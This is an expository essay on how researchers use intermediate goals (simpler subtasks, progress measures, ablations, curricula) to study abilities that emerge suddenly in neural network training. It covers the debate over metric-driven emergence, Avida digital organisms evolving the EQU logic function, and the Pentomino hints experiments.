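# Splitting hard tasks into intermediate goals to study how complex behaviour emerges in training

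## What intermediate goals are and why they are used to study emergence

An intermediate goal is a simpler task, or a computation inside a system, that a researcher chooses because it probably helps with a harder task. For example, someone studying how a neural network learns to add long numbers might choose adding single digits or carrying a one. Researchers use intermediate goals to study emergence, in which an ability that was absent or too weak to detect appears during training, often within a short part of the run.

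### Training, and abilities that appear suddenly

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets. The network receives an input and produces an output, and a program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right one. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A language model learns this way to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies no right answer. The system acts, a rule scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The starting parameters and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so researchers can compare runs that differ only in seed to see how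 much of an outcome is due to chance.

Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They can test these later on any task, including tasks nobody had in mind when training began. To determine when an ability emerges, they set a threshold, such as 80% of answers correct, and take the first checkpoint that passes it as the emergence time. A plateau is a period of training in which the score or loss on the hard task hardly changes.

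Each training update changes a language model's parameters only a little, the training rule stays the same, and the overall loss tends to fall gradually. Particular abilities, however, often improve less steadily. The essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes an early case from the first GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model. At some point in training, its ability to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative jumped, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The necessary pieces may have been building up without showing in the score, or the ability may have formed quickly. A curve of the final score cannot distinguish these possibilities, so researchers also measure progress on simpler intermediate goals.

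### Four uses of an intermediate goal

A researcher can reward a simpler task or teach it first, then compare the results with runs that had no such help. In one such experiment, researchers rewarded self-copying computer programs for performing easier logic functions as well as a hard one, and the programs evolved the hard one. If the hard ability appears only in the helped runs, or much sooner in them, the simpler task is a useful step towards it. This doesn't show whether an unassisted system would take the same route, because the researcher chose the intermediate step.

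Measuring takes fewer resources and doesn't alter the training run. The researcher tests every checkpoint on simple component tasks and on a composite task that combines several of them. This shows only the order in which the model learns the tasks. Single-digit addition may precede long addition because long addition uses it, but also because it is easier, or more common in the data, or because both depend on something nobody measured. When the intermediate goal is an internal computation, researchers can track a progress measure, which is tied to the mechanism behind the final score and changes earlier or more smoothly than that score. In small networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock), such measures rise while the score on unseen problems is still flat.

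Ablation means disabling part of a system to see what stops working. It tests whether an ability depends on that part at that moment, but it doesn't show how the ability arose. A part that matters in the final model may have taken over its job late in training, and a part that was essential earlier may no longer be there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, illustrates this distinction with induction heads, small parts of a language model that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Removing one from the final model shows that the final model needs it. Olsson and colleagues tested the stronger claim that the formation of induction heads causes the ability to use earlier text. They changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer.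 One-layer models then gained the ability, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier.

A researcher can instead withhold an intermediate goal by leaving out the relevant data, dropping the reward or penalising the internal structure, then train to the end and see whether the hard ability still appears. If it appears on time, it did not need the missing step. A delay is harder to interpret, because withholding the goal may have disrupted training in other ways. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which deleting some personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of the personal information that remained. A withholding experiment therefore needs a control that disrupts training about as much but still lets the model reach the intermediate goal.

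### Shaping and curriculum learning

Teaching the easy part first is much older than neural networks. Animal trainers call it shaping, a term from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work. The trainer rewards a rough approximation of the desired act, then only closer ones, until the animal does something it would almost never have done all at once. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) credits this tradition and traces the idea in machine learning back at least to Elman, who in 1993 trained a network on a simple grammar and concluded that it had to start small. Rohde and Plaut seriously questioned that conclusion in 1999. A curriculum is an order of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. Bengio and colleagues defined it more precisely by requiring that the training examples become more varied at each stage and that an example's weight never decrease once it has been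 added.

In one 2009 experiment, a network had to sort small grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes. The experimenters tried several switching times, with 20 random seeds for each. The networks did best when they spent half of the permitted 256 passes through the data on the easy shapes. But those networks had also seen more examples in total, so the experimenters trained others on both sets mixed together. These did significantly worse than the networks that saw the easy shapes first, so the order mattered as well as the extra data. The experiment cannot show how the concept of a rectangle divides into parts, because a square is a special case of a rectangle, not a component of it. Its aim was to train a better network, whereas studies of emergence use the same method to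 find out which components make up a hard ability.

### A task of ten steps

Much of the apparent suddenness of emergence can come from multiplying the success probabilities of individual steps. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of completing the task is then *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right | Gain on the whole from one more percentage point per step |
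|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.02 points |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 1.4 points |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 4.1 points |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.6 points |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model must get all of them right. As its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, its success rate on the whole task rises only from 0.1% to 11%. A later rise from 0.9 to 0.99 per step takes the success rate from 35% to 90%. A small test makes the early progress look even flatter, because a model with a true success rate of 0.001 will score exactly zero on 100 problems about nine times in ten.

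Multiplying probabilities can also affect the order in which skills appear. If success on each component is independent, the probability of success on the composite task is the product of the component probabilities, so it is never larger than any of them. If the researcher applies the same threshold to every task, the composite task cannot pass it before its components do, and the fact that the components appeared first may simply result from the multiplication.

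Solving the formula for length gives *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*, the longest task that a model with step accuracy *p* completes with a chosen probability *s*. With a step accuracy of 0.9, a model has at least an even chance of completing tasks of up to six steps. With 0.99, the limit rises to 68 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in step accuracy, which look like slowing progress, can mean large gains in the length of task that a model can complete.

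All of this assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If they don't, the success rate for the whole task can be much higher or lower. For example, a task with ten independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds about 35% of the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the task succeeds 90% of the time. If every attempt contains exactly one failure, which occurs equally often at each step, the task never succeeds. The same per-step accuracy is therefore compatible with any overall success rate from 0 to 90%.

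For AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, the evidence is that one error makes others more likely. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) reports a test built from chains of software bugs, 304 of them from 54 projects. Agents fixed 58.9% when each bug started from a correct version of the code and 36.5% when they had to work on top of their own earlier changes. Recovery has the opposite effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that notices and repairs a mistake can succeed where the formula counts a failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, calls independent error a useful null model and not a confirmed law, which seems right. If errors are independent, four repairs with an 80% chance of success each should all succeed about 41% of the time, so only a score well away from 41% needs further explanation.

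### Is emergence a product of the metric?

The best-known dispute in this field began with model size rather than training time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. They collected dozens of examples. On one test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

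Wei and colleagues themselves raised the main objection, that a metric which gives credit only for an exactly correct answer may hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get exactly right, and because they could not predict from the smooth loss at what model size the jump would come.

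In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the objection into a theory with testable predictions. If the probability of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size, then accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is roughly that probability to the power *L*, as in the ten-step arithmetic. This assumes that token errors are independent, which they acknowledge in a footnote is untrue but defend as an approximation. They tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with size rather than jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test problems, they found that even the smallest models performed above chance.

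They then went through the published cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use those metrics, because if most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever their cause. Their other demonstration is harder to dismiss. They took image networks that improved smoothly and counted an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff, which made the improvement look like a sudden new ability.

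Multiple-choice questions involve no chain of tokens, so multiplication cannot explain a sudden jump in their scores. They are graded with a thresholded metric, which gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates the effect with a hidden score that grows with the logarithm of model size. The reported result switches from 0 to 1 when the hidden score passes a cutoff, even though the hidden score grows smoothly. Over a whole test, the jump stays sharp only if many questions cross their cutoffs at about the same model size; otherwise the curve rises more gradually.

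Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some claimed emergent abilities of language models were mirages, not that such abilities are impossible. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that he did not find the case against emergence convincing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gave a more useful reply, with data. It scored saved checkpoints on two examination-style tests, MMLU and C-Eval, by the probability given to the correct choice and by the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. Performance still turned upward at a particular level of pre-training loss. In the 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, however, the jumps of the LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, so whether a continuous metric removes a jump depends on the task and the models. A bend in a plot against loss is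 also weaker evidence of emergence than a sudden jump during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting sharp rises in the probability of the correct token during training.

So the metric explains some reported cases but not others, as Barez and colleagues also conclude. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. For someone who needs every digit of a sum to be correct, the jump in exact answers is real even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

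### Smooth scores and sudden mechanisms

A score can improve smoothly even when the mechanism behind it changes abruptly. Suppose a model learns a thousand separate skills, each in an instant, with common ones early and rare ones late. Its overall loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. Each new skill lowers the loss slightly, so the curve slopes gently even though the model learned no single skill gradually. Zhao presents a model of this kind, which is one explanation of how overall loss can fall steadily while abilities appear abruptly.

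Gradual changes inside a model can also add up to a sharp transition. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, many attention heads (the parts of a language model that pass information between positions in a text) slowly came to behave like induction heads. Their contributions mostly added up, and the sum produced a sharp transition that no single head showed. A score can even stay stable while some components take over a computation from others. The shape of a behavioural curve is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism, which researchers have to study by measuring inside the model or intervening on it.

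### What forecasters need

Emergence particularly concerns people who try to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. If a dangerous ability can appear after a little more training, failing to find it at the latest checkpoint offers limited assurance about the finished model. A measure that changes before the ability appears would give warning. Partial credit for intermediate goals is the obvious candidate, and models often make partial progress on tasks they can't complete. On the 108 computer-use tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the models in one analysis completed between 4.6% and 14.0%, and made partial progress without finishing on between 50.0% and 67.6%.

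Some forecasts depend on a threshold for success. The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long humans take to do it, and estimates the length at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports METR's finding that this length had been doubling about every seven months, and that the doubling time was nearly the same at an 80% threshold (213 days, compared with 212 at 50%). If agents succeed or fail at each step of a task independently, the 80% length is always about a third of the 50% length, so both would double at the same rate. But the rates would also match under any other account in which the curve of success rate against task length shifts without changing shape.

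Other forecasts are built from an agent's results on parts of a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines a method that Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024 for dangerous tasks that an agent almost never completes. The evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and use the results to estimate its chance of completing the whole task. The estimate depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. With four milestones, a 1% chance at each and twenty attempts, an agent that keeps the milestones it has passed is a few hundred times likelier to finish than one that must go back to the start. The prepared states are also a weakness, because an agent may do better from them than from states it produced itself, just as agents did better on bugs in correct code than when working on top of their own changes.

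In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) see the main obstacle one stage earlier, in identifying the skills that make up an ability. If those skills each improve predictably, researchers should be able to use them to forecast the ability, but they are unlikely to have an accurate list of the skills for many abilities of interest. Researchers have also found nearly all the known early-warning signals in hindsight, by analysing a fully formed mechanism, deriving a measure from it, and applying that measure to the saved checkpoints.

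Anwar and colleagues also require any measure of this kind to faithfully track the ability in question. Without that requirement, it is easy to find a measure that improves smoothly and predictably. For example, when two random four-digit numbers are added, the sum begins with a 1 about three times in five. A model that has learned only to write a number of the right length starting with 1 will therefore need fewer corrections than one that writes nonsense, even though it has not begun to add.

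## Digital organisms that evolved a hard logic function

In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, a team of evolutionary biologists and computer scientists, ran one of the clearest tests of whether simpler tasks can make a hard one reachable. Their paper, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, addressed a difficulty Charles Darwin saw in his own theory. An organ such as the eye is far too complex to appear in one step, so Darwin reasoned that it must have evolved through many simpler forms, some of which may have served other purposes. Biologists can rarely check this in detail, because the intermediate forms died out and the fossil record has gaps. Lenski and colleagues instead evolved computer programs, so they could record every ancestor and decide which abilities were useful.

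### How Avida works

The Avida software contains a population of small programs that copy themselves. Each program, or digital organism, has a genome made of 26 kinds of instruction, which a simulated processor executes one after another. Some of these instructions copy the genome. In the 2003 experiments, each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into a different one, and each copied genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. There was room for only 3,600 organisms, so once the space was full, each new organism replaced another nearby. Organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants.

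Executing instructions takes energy, and an organism obtains energy faster if it performs certain logic functions. It reads in 32-bit strings, combines them and outputs a result. It earns the reward only once per function, and only if all 32 bits of the result are right.

Just one of the 26 instructions is a logic operation. This is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. An organism must build every other function out of NANDs, using further instructions to move the intermediate results around. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions, EQU (short for "equals"), gives 1 wherever the two inputs are the same. It takes at least five NANDs, for example these:

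1. *c* = NAND(*a*, *b*)
2. *d* = NAND(*a*, *c*)
3. *e* = NAND(*b*, *c*)
4. *f* = NAND(*d*, *e*)
5. EQU = NAND(*f*, *f*)

The fourth line produces XOR, which gives 1 where the inputs differ, and the fifth inverts it to give EQU. An organism that performs XOR therefore already does most of the logic that EQU requires. Even so, the shortest program for EQU that Lenski and colleagues wrote by hand had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

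The reward for a function grows as 2 to the power of the number of NANDs it needs.

| NANDs needed | Functions | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, (A or not B) | 4 |
| 3 | OR, (A and not B) | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

These multipliers combine, so an organism that performs all nine functions obtains energy 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as fast as one of the same length that performs none. Every population started from identical organisms with 50 instructions, 15 for copying and 35 that did nothing. These organisms could perform none of the functions, and no single mutation could give them even the easiest one. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations, based on the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

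### What happened when the rewards changed

Lenski and colleagues kept everything else the same and varied which functions earned energy.

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

When only EQU earned a reward, no population evolved it, although it would still have multiplied an organism's energy by 32. These populations tried more genotypes on average than the populations with all nine rewards (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million), because their genomes stayed smaller and reproduced faster, so too little searching doesn't explain the failure. The experiment shows that the simpler rewards made a very large difference, but it doesn't prove that EQU is unreachable without them, since zero successes in 50 runs is compatible with a true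 success rate of up to about 6%.

The experimenters ran the 360 populations under 36 sets of rewards, ten populations to each. Eight sets each left out the reward for one of the eight simpler functions, and the other 28 each left out the rewards for a different pair. EQU evolved at least once under every set. Its evolution needed rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one. If it had depended on selection for XOR, for example, all 80 populations that received no reward for XOR should have failed to evolve EQU. The same reasoning applies to each of the other simpler functions and to every pair.

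An organism can still perform a function that is no longer rewarded, because the function might arise as a by-product. So Lenski and colleagues also examined the parents of the first EQU organisms in the 23 successful populations. These parents performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each of the eight functions was missing from at least one parent. This is only supporting evidence, because a lineage can build on a function and then lose it.

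The experiment doesn't show how few simpler functions would have been enough, since each of the 36 sets still rewarded at least six. Ten populations per set are also too few to rank the functions by usefulness. The fall from 46% to 34% may be due to chance, but we would also expect such a fall if most of the simpler functions help a little and others can replace them.

### One lineage, mutation by mutation

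In one successful population, Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common organism at the end. They counted a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111 of 344. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness (the expected rate of reproduction), 48 had no effect on it and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the 45 steps that raised fitness produced a function that the parent lacked, and in six of these the organism lost a simpler function as it gained a harder one.

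A single mutation produced EQU. To find out what else the function depended on, the experimenters replaced each of the organism's 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing. EQU disappeared in 35 cases, and simpler functions also depended on 22 of those instructions. Mutations since the ancestor had supplied 27 of the 35, and 26 of these were in place before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. A graph of whether the lineage could perform EQU would have stayed flat for 110 steps and then jumped, although most of the necessary code had accumulated along the way.

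These replacements are ablations, and in another population they gave a misleading count: EQU seemed to need only 17 instructions, fewer than in the handwritten program. The genome contained partly redundant code, so replacing one instruction at a time did not reveal every instruction that EQU used.

The mutation just before EQU, at step 110, was harmful. It removed the organism's ability to perform the NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genotype. To test whether EQU depended on the mutation or just happened to arrive straight after it, Lenski and colleagues reversed the mutation in the first EQU organism. EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation was necessary in that genome. Anyone tracking NAND as an intermediate goal would have seen its score fall just before EQU emerged.

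The other successful populations took different routes. EQU first appeared anywhere from step 51 to step 721, although 16 mutations could have been enough. A single mutation completed it in 19 populations and a double mutation in four. In 20 of these 23 populations, that final change also destroyed at least one function that the parent had performed. Five populations had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared, and in three of them, reversing that mutation eliminated EQU.

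*Gene duplications potentiate adaptive evolution of complex traits* (Moreno, Haynes and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that evolution reuses existing code. In this later experiment, Avida's copying errors could duplicate whole stretches of genome. EQU evolved in 10 of 30 populations with these duplications. It evolved in 2 of 30 populations without them, which started with genomes ten times as long, padded with inert instructions. For functions needing three NANDs or fewer, the padded genomes did at least as well. Duplicating working code therefore had an advantage over adding extra space only for the hard functions.

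### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues chose a hard function, EQU, that breaks down into easier ones, and they rewarded each of these. They expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck". They replied that useful simpler functions are "precisely what evolutionary theory requires", and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good defence of Darwin's argument, which concerns what can happen when simpler features are useful. The reply doesn't show how often nature, or the training of a neural network, provides such steps.

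Another criticism, made by Nelson and Sanford (2011) in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, is that Avida studies had consistently used extremely large benefits. When they reduced the benefit of a new function to about 20% of fitness, only half of the functions evolved. At 7.5% or less, none evolved, and organisms lost functions they already had. This is unsurprising because, at the high mutation rate used in 2003, a function that depends on 30 instructions mutates in about 7% of copies, so selection could hardly preserve it for a benefit of a few percent. Most real organisms copy their genes far more accurately and can retain much smaller advantages. The cutoff is therefore specific to Avida's settings, but it confirms that a step's benefit must be large enough for selection to preserve it despite copying errors.

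Barton and Zuidema (2003), commenting on the experiment in *Evolution*, thought it broadly unsurprising that EQU depended on rewarded steps leading up to it. They also found the harmful steps less surprising than they might seem. Suppose a mutation arises at rate *μ*₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction *s*. Its carriers persist for about 1/*s* generations, and in that time a second mutation, arising at rate *μ*₂, may turn the loss into a gain. Such pairs arise at a rate of about *μ*₁*μ*₂/*s*, compared with *μ*₁ for a single helpful mutation.

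At Avida's mutation rate and population size, useful pairs of mutations are rare but not negligible. A specific substitution at a specific place occurs in about one copy in 10,000, or once every three generations in a population of 3,600. A specific pair whose first mutation halves fitness arises about once in 14,000 generations, which is nearly the length of a full run. If many pairs can lead to EQU, some will probably appear. At a mutation rate 100 times lower, each pair would be 10,000 times rarer, so Barton and Zuidema thought this route unlikely in most real organisms.

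They complained more generally that Lenski and colleagues had neglected population genetics. With a complete record of every ancestor, it should be possible to use the mutation rates and fitnesses to predict how long EQU takes to evolve. In the 2003 experiments, Lenski and colleagues counted successes under different rewards but did not make such a prediction.

A later study, *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013), prevented harmful mutations from occurring in some populations. These populations ended with lower fitness than unrestricted ones. In a blog post about the work, Covert reports that only 36 harmful mutations in 50 unrestricted populations led to larger gains, and that continued evolution depended on 11 of them.

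### Harder functions without larger rewards

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, removed the rising scale of rewards. Any of the nine functions gave an organism the resource it needed to reproduce, and EQU earned no more than NOT, which the ancestor could already perform. The experimenters added parasites to half of the populations. These are programs that can infect a host only if they perform at least one function that the host performs, and they take 80% of the host's processing time. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

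A host can escape by switching to a function that the parasites around it don't perform. This alone could lead hosts to cycle between two easy functions, but individual parasites evolved to perform four or five, so going back to an old function gave little protection. The functions that hosts hadn't yet used were usually harder.

Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by pitting one host against one parasite at a time, which removed the variety of parasites. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts without parasites. In other runs, they either fixed the mix of parasites as it was halfway through an earlier run or replayed the changes in the mix from that run. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could evolve in response to them.

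So a hard function can evolve without a reward that grows with difficulty. The result leaves open whether simpler functions are necessary, because all nine functions still provided the resource. But useful simpler functions are not sufficient. Populations without parasites could get the resource from eight of them and never reached EQU, since an organism living on NOT gained nothing by switching. In 2003 the extra energy from harder functions favoured switching, and in this experiment parasites did.

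The choice of steps also matters. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with random programs that had to evolve even the ability to copy themselves. Programs that evaluated a given polynomial correctly got more opportunities to interact, and so to copy themselves. When each population of 524,288 programs worked on a single polynomial, only the simplest polynomials were solved, and partial credit for numerically close answers made no significant difference. The researchers then divided the same number of programs into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial, and let 5% of interactions draw a partner from the whole population. The divided population solved many more polynomials, including quadratics and cubics.

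Cicala and colleagues also tried teaching the tasks in sequence. On quadratics and cubics, ordering them from easy to hard worked markedly worse than ordering them by the ancestry of successful programs in the linked groups. A task's difficulty was therefore a poor guide to how useful it was as a stepping stone. The numerical closeness of an answer was also a poor guide to how close a program was to solving the task.

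### Measuring hidden progress by replaying evolution

A complete record of a population also lets researchers measure progress without guessing what the intermediate steps are. They can restart evolution many times from a saved generation, with different random choices, and count how often it reaches the goal. Ferguson and Lalejini did this in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026), for programs that had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 populations found a solution, and the researchers restarted each of these populations 100 times from every generation before its solution.

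In one population, the best program's score reached 75% at generation 28 and was still there at generation 39, when the share of restarts that ended in a solution jumped from 1% to 40%. The original population found its solution at generation 75. In another population, the best score climbed past 75%, but the chance of finding a solution did not rise. The best score can therefore be a poor guide to how likely a population is to find a solution.

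Researchers could do the same with a neural network by restarting training from each checkpoint with new seeds. This would require many training runs, and at least one run would first have to succeed.

### How evolution differs from gradient training

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates which small parameter changes will lower the loss. In Avida, mutations instead arise at random, and selection then acts on whole organisms.

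Random mutation can nevertheless have the same average effect as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network whose parameters *x* all receive small random changes with standard deviation *σ*. The procedure keeps the changes if the loss *U* does not rise. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, it keeps them with probability *e*^(−*β*Δ*U*), where *β* sets how strict the test is. They proved that, for very small changes and averaged over many runs, the parameters follow

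d*x*/d*t* = −(*βσ*²/2) ∇*U*,

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2. The equivalence does not extend to more complicated evolutionary schemes, but related methods work on large networks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models with billions of parameters by scoring randomly altered copies and shifting the parameters towards the alterations that scored well.

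Avida differs from these cases because its changes are never small. Replacing one instruction with another can destroy a function, and an output with 31 correct bits is rewarded no more than a random one. A network that learns to predict text gets much finer feedback, because raising the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.02 already lowers the loss. The failure of all 50 EQU-only populations therefore doesn't imply that a network trained only on a hard task must fail. Its loss may decrease with partial progress that no researcher has identified as an intermediate goal.

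The parallel is closer for reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward. If every attempt fails, all attempts earn the same reward and training has no basis for favouring one over another, which is why some researchers reward language models for solving parts of a problem. However, ordinary gradient training adjusts a single set of parameters, whereas Avida maintains thousands of variants at once, so a badly damaged organism can survive for a generation or two beside healthy ones. Lenski and colleagues also left the rewards unchanged throughout each run, so their result concerns rewarding easy and hard tasks together, not teaching the easy ones first.

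## Teaching a network to name shapes before comparing them

A neural network might learn a hard task from the final answer alone, because gradient training gives finer feedback than the rewards in Avida. *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2013) describes an image task on which this seemed to fail. A network learned to compare three shapes after being taught to name each one, while most methods without that training did no better than guessing. Five years later, two other researchers solved the task without teaching the network to name shapes first.

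### The task and the two-part network

Each image is 64 by 64 black or white pixels and contains three Pentominoes, shapes built from five squares. The network must determine whether all three are the same kind, and guessing is right about half the time. A shape can appear in any of four rotations and two sizes, and some kinds are mirror images of others. Gülçehre and Bengio name nine kinds, although their networks have codes for ten.

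The program that draws the images divides each one into 64 patches of 8 by 8 pixels and centres each shape in its own patch. The lower part of the network processes one patch at a time, using the same parameters for all of them, and produces 11 numbers, one for each kind of shape and one for an empty patch. The upper part receives all 704 numbers and produces the yes-or-no answer. A standardisation layer between the two parts rescales each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a batch of images.

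Gülçehre and Bengio used the kind of shape in each patch as the intermediate target, which they call a hint. They first trained the lower part of the network to name the shape in each patch, then trained the upper part to answer the question from the lower part's outputs. For comparison, they trained networks with the same two-part structure on the final answer only.

Naming the shapes is easy in this arrangement because each one sits in the centre of its patch. Ten kinds in eight variants therefore give at most 80 patterns, and a set of 40,000 images contains about 1,500 examples of each. The lower part of the network learned to name the shapes perfectly in a single pass through those images. The hints also add a lot of information, since each image comes with 64 labels instead of one.

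### Results with and without the hints

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on new images, from the journal version of *Knowledge Matters* (2016).

| Method | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
| Larger two-part network without hints | – | – | 6.7 |
| Generic network with Lp units | 50.5 | 45.0 | 31.9 |
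| Maxout convolutional network | 49.5 | 50.1 | 44.6 |
| Ordinary fully connected network | 49.3 | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| Support vector machine | 50.2 | 50.2 | 49.6 |

Decision trees, random forests, nearest neighbours and a standard convolutional network (a type designed for images) all stayed within two percentage points of chance. Two-part networks also stayed in that range when their lower part had first learned to reconstruct patches without being told what they contained, so practice on the patches was not enough by itself.

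In January 2013, Gülçehre and Bengio posted an abstract reporting that every method without hints performed at chance. By July they had reported much better results from some variants, including the 6.7%. They still wrote in the 2016 abstract that "black-box" algorithms could not beat chance, which doesn't fit the 31.9% for Lp units, a type of unit that learns how to pool its inputs.

Even with hints, the network got 30.7% of new images wrong after training on 20,000 images. The errors probably come from the comparison step, because the upper part of the network doesn't share parameters between positions, and 20,000 images can't include all 41,664 ways to place three shapes in 64 patches.

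The hints helped even when used only briefly. In another experiment, Gülçehre and Bengio trained a network with hints for one pass through 40,000 images, after which it still got 39% of new images wrong. They then trained it on the final answer alone, and by the eighteenth pass it made no errors. The same network without the pass with hints did not generalise as well after 61 passes. So the hints only had to give training a good starting point, unlike the permanent rewards in Avida.

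Without the standardisation layer, the two-part network stayed at chance with or without hints, so hints alone were not enough. An experimenter who had left out that layer might have concluded that naming shapes does not help a network compare them.

### Replacing the pixels with codes

To find out how much of the difficulty came from comparing shapes, Gülçehre and Bengio replaced the pixels in each patch with a code. When the code contained only the kind of shape, a network with one hidden layer learned the task perfectly within a few passes through the training data. When it contained the kind, rotation and size in separate slots, two types of neural network again made no errors on new examples, but a support vector machine got 35.6% wrong and a random forest 40.5%.

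A less convenient code gave each of the 80 combinations of kind, rotation and size its own symbol, so the input didn't show which eight symbols stood for the same kind of shape. A network with tanh units learned the training examples perfectly but got 22.5% of the others wrong. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several sums, stayed at chance for about 120 iterations, then improved until it made no errors. This is a small case of emergence after a plateau. The network had no hints, so it must have learned from the final answers which symbols to treat as equivalent.

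In the last control, two patches matched only if their symbols were identical, so there were 80 kinds and nothing to group. The tanh network did about as badly as before, getting 25.8% wrong. Comparing is therefore itself hard when there are many kinds, and naming helps partly by reducing 80 possibilities to ten.

### Why training might stall

Gülçehre and Bengio attributed the difficulty to combining two highly nonlinear tasks. Naming is nonlinear because rotated and enlarged copies of a shape may have few pixels in common. Comparing resembles XOR, whose output can't be determined from either input alone. If every kind of shape is equally common in "yes" and "no" images, the output of even a perfect detector for one kind in one patch is uncorrelated with the answer. The lower part of the network gains little from naming shapes until the upper part compares them, which the upper part can't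 learn to do until it receives something like names.

They described the result as an effective local minimum. A true local minimum is a setting of the parameters from which every small change makes the loss worse. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012) used the broader term for any point at which training appears stuck, even if a better optimiser could still make progress. By this definition, whether a network is stuck depends on the optimiser as well as the task. Bengio theorised that people get stuck in the same way, and learn abstract ideas because other people give them hints. The Pentomino results are compatible with that theory but provide little evidence about people.

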